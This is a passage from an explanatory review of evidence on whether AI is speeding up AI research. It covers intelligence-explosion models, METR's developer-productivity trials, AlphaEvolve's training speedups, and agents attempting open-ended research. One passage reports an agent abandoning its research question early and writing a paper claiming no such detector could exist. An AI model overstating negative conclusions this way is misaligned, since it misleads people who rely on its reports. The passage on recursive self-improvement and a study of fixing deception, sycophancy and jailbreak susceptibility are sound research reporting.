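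The threshold is just as uncertain. Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from 1.5 times a year for small models to ten times for everything that goes into a model. If the true figure is 2.5 times and the other values stay the same, the required gain rises to 18%. At six times, the central estimate in the paper that introduced the ECI, it falls to about 9%, roughly the reported gain. At ten times, it falls to 7%, and acceleration would already be self-sustaining. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

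Other figures in the same paper suggest that the threshold is further away. Estimates based on work from 2023 imply that an extra ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more compute for running AI researchers. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the effect of that compute on total research effort is proportional to its share of research spending. Even at 30%, one ECI point would add 15% to research effort only if running AI took up about half of research spending, and no company publishes that share.

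### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

AI research gets harder because researchers have already made some of the easy discoveries, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Whether AI's help can outpace this difficulty depends on what Davidson and Houlden call r, the number of times that software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling software also doubles the research workforce, so progress accelerates if r is above one.

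Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that it probably is. They estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, probably faster than research effort has grown. Davidson and Houlden then made a more detailed estimate, starting from data on image recognition:

| Step | Estimate of r |
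|---|---|
| Growth in the efficiency of training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, tools and other additions improve them further | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stays fixed | 1.7 |
| Easy gains run out before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden gave a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. The step from 1.4 to 2.8 is a compromise between the results of small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the same sequence would end at about 0.6. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

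Most of the speed in their scenario comes at the start, when 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each researcher. They estimated that this would make software progress about eight times faster, with a range of two to 32. The effect of r is smaller, because at their median values each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the previous one. On this basis, they gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace would fit into one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

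### The need for experiments

Even an unlimited number of researchers would have to test their ideas, and experiment compute is the computing power a laboratory uses for those tests. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily researchers' thinking can replace experiment compute. Suppose a laboratory has 100 times as many researchers but no extra compute, and both inputs were equally important at first. If σ is 2, its effective research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, its effective research effort almost doubles, and adding even more researchers could never take it past double.

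Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace employees with compute, it should use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. This comparison gave a σ of 2.58, which would make an explosion plausible. But frontier models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more compute each year. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model, their estimate of σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

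The data are too limited to show which of these results is right. There were only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the headcounts included staff who did no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction would matter little if it had stayed constant, but a changing fraction would distort both results. The second would be especially affected, because the assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company in every year.

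Forethought mainly replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. In interviews for *AI 2027*, AI researchers estimated that with a tenth of the compute their progress would be only 40% slower. Davidson and Houlden add that algorithms kept improving even though laboratories could never run more frontier-sized experiments as their compute grew, because frontier models grew too.

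Whitfill and Wu point out that an algorithmic advance raises the effective size of a new frontier model as much as that of an experiment. A laboratory can therefore run more experiments of a fixed quality, but not more that match its latest model. The reply that experiments will need less compute is convincing if small experiments predict what happens in large models, but weak if researchers have to keep testing near the frontier. Davidson and Houlden's own model sets σ at one, between the two estimates, so compute limits the speed of progress but never stops it completely.

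### Training runs and data

A better algorithm may also need a large training run before it is useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic efficiency for pre-training grew about 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. If this gap is inherent to the technology, an AI limited to a fixed number of chips would soon run out of improvements that work at that scale. Researchers also expected more compute every year, so they had little reason to search for methods that suited less of it, which might explain the gap instead. Davidson and Houlden allowed for fixed hardware by lowering r from 3 to 1.7.

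Training a new model can also take months, and the model can't help with research until it's trained. Forethought expects efficiency gains to shorten training runs, although a laboratory that uses part of each gain to train faster has less left for improving capability. The supply of chips is also unlikely to stay fixed in practice, because more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute. This feedback loop would also accelerate progress, but it would depend on how quickly companies can build data centres.

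The evidence on data is mostly argument. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, claims that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering web text probably gives a one-time gain, but AI might be able to keep producing tasks for reinforcement learning, especially where a program can check the answers.

### Work that only people can do

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models what happens while some research still needs people. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research each unit of compute produces on those tasks. If only the output per unit of compute grows, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only AI's share of tasks grows, the same chips have to cover more work. Both must improve fast enough, and extra improvement in one can't make up for too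 little in the other.

In his model, if AI could do half the research tasks, even unlimited compute could raise output to only about six times what human researchers produce alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. AI never does every task in this model, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli used the growth of METR's time horizons to estimate how fast AI's share of tasks is growing. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the returns for both AI's share of tasks and efficiency to be above one. He estimated the first at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the second at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random from the uncertainty in each input, 49% of the draws led to self-sustaining acceleration. That share was zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress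 and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. His result therefore depends most on the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which can also reverse the conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues.

The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so the 49% is not a forecast for real laboratories. The return of 3.45 may also be too high, because METR's time horizons come mostly from well-specified tasks. If the last tasks left to humans need judgement, AI may take them over more slowly than the growth of time horizons implies. Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. But those comparisons covered the choice of the next step in an existing project, which is easier than deciding which project is worth starting.

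### Amplification that nobody can see yet

These models show whether growth would accelerate, but an observer might not notice when the acceleration begins. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) studies this onset with a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. The number is the research productivity that AI gains feed back into development, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If it is above one, a small improvement leads to larger ones over successive generations of models, and if it is below one, the effect fades. The threshold closely resembles that of Cunningham and colleagues, but Burtsev adds the delay before an improvement leads to better research tools.

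Crossing the threshold may change very little at first. Suppose research is getting harder at a rate that cuts its productivity by almost two-thirds in a year, and an improvement takes half a year to feed back into research. A small lead in capability would then take nearly 11 years to double with a reproduction number of 1.1, or about 16 months with a reproduction number of 2. More staff and chips could shorten the doubling time, but never to less than the half-year delay.

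More money and compute can also speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. The ECI's faster rise from 2024 is probably an example. A benchmark trend, whether steep or steady, is therefore poor evidence of whether amplification is happening. Better evidence would show how much each gain in capability adds to research productivity, and whether that amount is growing faster than the difficulty of further progress.

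Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. In Burtsev's scenario without feedback, human-level AI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. Feedback that never amplifies itself shortens these times to 21 and 74 years. A brief, weak period of amplification that ends well before human-level AI shortens them to 13 and 25 years. He chose the numbers to show different patterns, and none of the feedback values comes from measurements of real laboratories.

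Burtsev's model also allows an industry to cross the threshold when no single company has. For example, three laboratories might each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work and gain another 0.3 from each competitor's advances. Each laboratory's improvements would fade in isolation, but the combined number is 1.2. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss amplification across the industry, particularly if researchers and ideas move easily between laboratories.

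## Do AI tools make programmers faster?

The finding that AI research probably isn't speeding itself up yet relied on engineers' own reports that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Such reports can be wrong even about whether AI made people faster or slower. In the best-known experiment, AI slowed programmers down, but they believed it had saved them time.

### A trial with 16 developers

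*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, that took two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. Because the tasks were defined in advance, producing more code or splitting the work into smaller pieces couldn't inflate AI's measured benefit. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 136 tasks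 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
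| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The raw times differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Correcting for this gives the 19% slowdown. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial only narrowly rules out no effect. It provides much stronger evidence that AI did not save these developers around 20% of their time.

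The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. But they misjudged how long work with AI would take compared with work without it. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison that the study does not fully explain why.

### Why the tools slowed them down

Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the output and reviewing it. Their screens also showed no activity for a somewhat larger share of the time.

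Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, which probably led them to use it on tasks they would have finished sooner without it. They also knew their code very well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, which made the AI less useful. Its output was unreliable, and developers accepted less than 44% of it and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning it up. Finally, the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that people pick up from years on a project.

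Another METR test, described in its *Progress Report* (2025), fits this last explanation. METR ran an AI agent, without a developer, on a few of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. The agent worked like a capable newcomer to the code, as did METR's contractors, who were much slower than the maintainers at repairing METR's software. Help of this kind saves little time for a developer who already knows the code well.

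Old or weak models probably didn't cause the slowdown, since most developers used models that were among the best at the time. Lack of practice is harder to rule out. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Those who had were about as slow with AI as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, but a group of 16 people is too small for firm conclusions from these comparisons. Developers also wrote 47% more lines of code with AI for each hour a task was forecast to take, but it is unclear whether they did more than the task required.

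The result therefore applies to experts working on mature code with the tools of early 2025. Someone starting a new program or working on unfamiliar code may have gained a lot from the same tools. Developers who relied heavily on AI may also have been less willing to join a study that would forbid it on half their tasks.

### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more varied projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR (2026) published the results from more than 800 tasks in February 2026:

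| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

For the returning developers, the estimate changed from a slowdown to a time saving. But both new intervals include zero, and the returning developers' interval overlaps slightly with the one from early 2025.

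METR believes the true savings were larger, because more developers now refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts seven to 57 minutes and the other three to 12 minutes, which saves 27.5% of the total time. If the developer submits only the first seven tasks, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

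Some participants were also less likely to finish a task when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mostly gave up on long tasks, the ones they finished would make work without AI look faster than it was. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers now ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, so it was hard to tell how long each task took.

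METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time saved. That seems right, although part of the argument relies on developers' expectations, which were badly wrong in the first trial. Many developers in that trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down on average, and some said it made the work take less effort. Developers who refuse to work without AI may therefore do so partly because it makes the work more comfortable. One participant in the second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

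METR is now changing the design and trying other methods. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept the conditions. Assigning fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones that suit AI, but the work would be less like what they normally do. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Fewer tasks would then be withheld, but enthusiastic AI users would be even less likely to join, and small effects would be harder to detect.

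In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) used a cheaper method on 5,305 records of work in Claude Code by seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time its staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures cover only tasks that the staff chose to give to Claude Code, including any they would never have done by hand, so they don't measure how much faster the staff became at their jobs.

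### More code, but fewer finished products than expected

Even a large gain for individual programmers may not carry over to their organisation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code.

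By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the 21.2 in early 2025. To separate AI's effect from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Their preferred estimate was a 46% increase in pull requests. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with colleagues who hadn't adopted AI yet, gave increases of 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but the size of the gain remains uncertain across this range. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so the researchers consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

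The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This fits METR's finding that AI helped little with mature code.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews filled much of the gap. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before. That is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not detect code that was merely harder to maintain.

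Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to releases and users. They had data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, and compared each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. For developers who had adopted autocomplete and both supervised and independent agents, they estimated these increases:

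| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage because someone still has to review the code, fit it together and decide when it is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the effort put into the next, so more code is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. Suppose 1% more code initially adds 0.5% to the next stage's output. At this elasticity, doubling the code would raise that output by 21% and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, if no extra effort went into that stage.

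They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not risen in any. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. For AI research, release figures are more relevant than download figures, since a tool a laboratory builds for itself doesn't need to attract the public.

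### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose that coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster. A ten-hour job with five hours of coding now takes 5 + 5/8, or about 5.6 hours. Overall, the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.78

A researcher who spends half their time coding would be only twice as fast if coding took no time. If coding takes up a quarter of their time, making it eight times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of less than 1.3.

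This calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that researchers at Anthropic have changed their mix, though not all his colleagues agree. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This figure measures code output, not coding speed. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half their time, code output could at most have doubled, however fast AI wrote it. Kwa infers that they are producing much more code relative to their other work because they find the extra code useful.

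In the simplest version of his model, research output is q_c^β × q_o^(1 − β), where q_c is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If code output rises by a factor M and other work stays the same, the researcher's total output rises by

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. AI then helps as much as making researchers 2.8 times as fast at everything would.

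This version fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at one. Kwa tried other values and calculated how fast coding would have to be to produce eight times as much code:

| Elasticity | Increase in coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
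| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend little time on it, so AI must have made coding extremely fast. If it is a good substitute, they code almost all day, and a smaller gain in speed is enough. This stability is partly luck, because it is greatest when code output rises about 7.4-fold. (The 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated is for substitution between successive stages of software production, so it doesn't belong in this table.)

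The result depends much more on the share of time that coding used to take. Kwa chose one half because that was roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. If the true share was a third, the formula gives an uplift of 2, and if it was a quarter, about 1.7.

Kwa also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which may well be false. When he allowed AI to speed up low-stakes code more than important code, his estimate of the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers who were allowed AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise in output by a middle value of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold rise, which reduces the uplift to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more than this, because AI was probably already writing most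 of the code in late 2025. Output per person still rose from 2.5 times the old level then to eight times in mid-2026.

Some of the new code may hardly be useful. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming every dependency between a project's tasks and redoing a whole statistical analysis for a single check. People may also write more code because writing it with AI is fun. If much of the increase came from Anthropic's product teams rather than its researchers, research would have sped up less.

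Kwa's central guess is an uplift of about 2.5. Rush finds an uplift of two plausible but objects to drawing such a firm conclusion from a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold, and Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 1.6. The GitHub data support Rush's caution. By the same formula, a 17-fold increase in lines of code would mean a fourfold gain in output, but releases rose by only 30%. This isn't a fair test of the formula, because releases can grow in size as well as number, but it shows how misleading lines of code can be as a measure of output.

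Even a correct figure for researchers would overstate the speed-up of research as a whole, because experiments also need compute. Kwa estimates the overall speed-up with a rule suggested by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, though the rule is also uncertain. Under this rule, research speed rises with the 0.55th power of researcher uplift if compute stays the same. An uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and the uplift in Rush's case makes it about 1.3 times as fast. To double the speed of research, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive.

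### What people can report about their own speed

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. At the median, they reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart of her data in an hour instead of a week, even though the chart hardly matters to the project.

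METR had good reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who like AI may have been more willing to reply.

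Reports from inside AI companies have similar problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* notes that it's unclear what Anthropic meant by the claim that Claude Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive. One straightforward reading, it suggests, is that the company would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast. By October 2026 informal staff polls had put the figure as high as 12 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

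Developers in 2025 overestimated how much AI sped them up by roughly 40 percentage points, but that figure should not be subtracted from such answers as a correction, because it comes from 16 people using older tools and nobody knows how large the gap is now. Self-reports are more useful for simple facts, such as which tasks people give to AI and whether they check the results. METR's trial also relied on developers to report how long each task had taken, but they didn't have to imagine how long it would have taken under other conditions.

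Repeated surveys can also show whether people believe AI is helping them more. METR's respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. However, they gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later, and a rising figure could reflect growing enthusiasm as well as better tools. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would at least show whether their forecasts match their later reports.

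The survey also asked how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary, but no one actually had to give up any pay. METR suggests taking the tools away from some respondents for a month to make the choice real, and also asking employers, since they receive most of the benefit.

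## AI systems that have improved AI training

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that rewrites programs to improve them. One of its rewrites had shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so AI had slightly sped up the training of its own successors. Speedups in programs are easier to measure than speedups in people's work, because engineers can time the old and new code.

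### How AlphaEvolve searches

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the procedure. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a function that runs any candidate program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It takes a program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
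2. It puts them into a prompt, together with their scores.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits to the program.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The program goes into the database with its score, and the better programs become starting points for later rounds.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying the variation. A bad edit does little harm, because the evaluator gives it a low score. AlphaEvolve therefore used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to produce many suggestions and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, for occasional better ones. The evaluator can start with easy tests and drop candidates that fail them, which saves computing time for promising ones.

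Google's data centres were an early application. A scheduler called Borg assigns each computing job to a machine. If a machine runs out of processor capacity while it still has free memory, no job can use that memory. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for ranking the machines that could take a job, and found this one:

score = −(a + b + a/b + b/a)

Here a is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and b is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs two processor cores and 8 GB of memory:

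| Free on the machine | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cores, 80 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |
| 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

The machine with 80 GB ranks last because the job would leave it with two cores and 72 GB, and much of that memory would probably go unused. The last two terms of the formula penalise this kind of imbalance, and the first two favour machines with plenty of room.

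The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and deployed it everywhere. By Google's own measurements, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Automating this task was safe because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already identified as able to run the job.

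### Why 23% became 1%

Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used in training Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip, and this one multiplies large matrices by dividing them into smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to the paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

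The difference follows from Amdahl's law, the same arithmetic that limits a researcher who codes faster but does everything else at the old speed. *AutoKernel* (2026), which describes an agent for speeding up kernels, gives it in this form:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

S is the overall speed-up, f is the share of the total time that the kernel used to take, and s is the kernel's own speed-up. For Gemini, s is 1.23 and the new training time is 0.99 of the old one, so

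(1 − f) + f/1.23 = 0.99

which gives an f of about 5%. In a training run of 100 days, the kernel would have taken about 5.3 days and would now take 4.3. The other 94.7 days are unchanged. Even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened the run by only about 5%. (Since the 1% is a rounded figure, the kernel's true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.) AutoKernel's agent uses the formula to decide which kernel deserves its effort, and moves on once it has doubled a kernel's speed or spent two hours on it.

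A 1% saving is valuable to a company that spends as much on training as Google, but it is small compared with ordinary progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed in their analysis of self-improvement, a 1% gain takes about three days. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with better language models, so there is a feedback loop, but this improvement adds very little to it.

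Saving engineers' time may be more important. Google DeepMind says optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve also made another kernel, FlashAttention, up to 32.5% faster and removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future Google AI chip. Many such gains could add up, although each one leaves less time for the next to save.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing those chips. In two days, the agent had also found better rules for managing a computer's cache, which had previously taken people months. Outside Google, it doubled the training speed of one of the largest models at Klarna, a payments company. These are Google DeepMind's claims, and it gave no details of the original code. Klarna's gain was much larger than Gemini's, probably because its code had more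 room for improvement. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to customers in July 2026, according to an updated post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

### Tests of research engineering

AlphaEvolve's results are successes that its developer chose to publish. Benchmarks give a fairer picture of how agents compare with people, because everyone gets the same problems. METR designed RE-Bench, the set of seven machine-learning problems that it released in November 2024, for this kind of comparison. Human experts made 71 attempts at the problems, each eight hours long. The result depended on how much time both sides had:

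| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the humans |
| 8 hours | The humans scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The humans scored twice as high |

The 2024 agents could write and test a solution much faster than a person, a large advantage when time was short. But they gained less from extra hours, while people kept improving their solutions. By the end of 2025, the best score was 1.13, compared with 1 for METR's own strong reference solution. Only about 24% of the experts' eight-hour attempts had matched or beaten that solution.

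Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar test that the company runs on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks. The last column of this table shows what the results would mean for code that originally took an hour:

| | Speed-up | New running time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | about 3 times | 20 minutes |
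| Skilled human, four to eight hours of work | about 4 times | 15 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 52 times | 1 minute 9 seconds |

Anthropic warns against reading the jump from 3 to 52 as a real-world training speed-up, since the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Amdahl's law implies that this code left a lot of room, because a program has to lose 98% of its running time to become 52 times faster. By contrast, the kernel in Gemini's training accounted for only about 5% of the training time, and Google's engineers had presumably already removed most of the obvious waste.

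The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. Claude clearly became much better at this kind of work in 11 months. The comparison with people is less certain because Anthropic gives no figure for a person who works on the problem for a week, and on RE-Bench people gained more from extra time than the agents did.

### Research questions without a score

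*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) aimed to test the parts of research that these benchmarks leave out, such as deciding what evidence would settle a question. It used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the answers. One question was how the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt are structured, and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data starts to receive data unlike any it has processed before.

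Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate budget for experiments. They had to produce a paper good enough for the conference. For each question, one of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The paper on personas got 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and the one on the detector got 1, a "Strong Reject".

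The agents did all the engineering. They ran experiments that took hundreds of GPU hours, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote code that reproduced every result. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing.

The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. They started with ideas similar to the original authors', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too quickly. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left to design better tests, but instead wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent working on personas had planned 42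 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

The agents also received AI-written reviews of their drafts. Their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Conference reviewing is unreliable too. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated. But the two AI-written papers weren't borderline, and both exceeded the page limit.

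A more serious problem is that no person tried to answer the same questions in six days; the original authors had spent months on them. The experiment therefore shows that the agents' work fell short of a good conference paper, but not how the agents compare with a researcher under the same deadline. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would not have helped, which is plausible because the agents didn't use all the time they had. The instructions may also have pushed the agents towards weak negative results by requiring a paper even if they found no answer.

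GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, repeated most of the same failures when it tried the detector question. It did find a dataset with real changes in the data, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mainly on small tests of different ideas. Anthropic's strongest model at the time might have done better, but Kirgis and colleagues could not test it because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

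### The same model with a score to raise

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in another 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). Its task was to find training methods that reduce ten known faults in small language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

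For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score and posted the result where the others could read it. The score came from three to five benchmarks. For each of them, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

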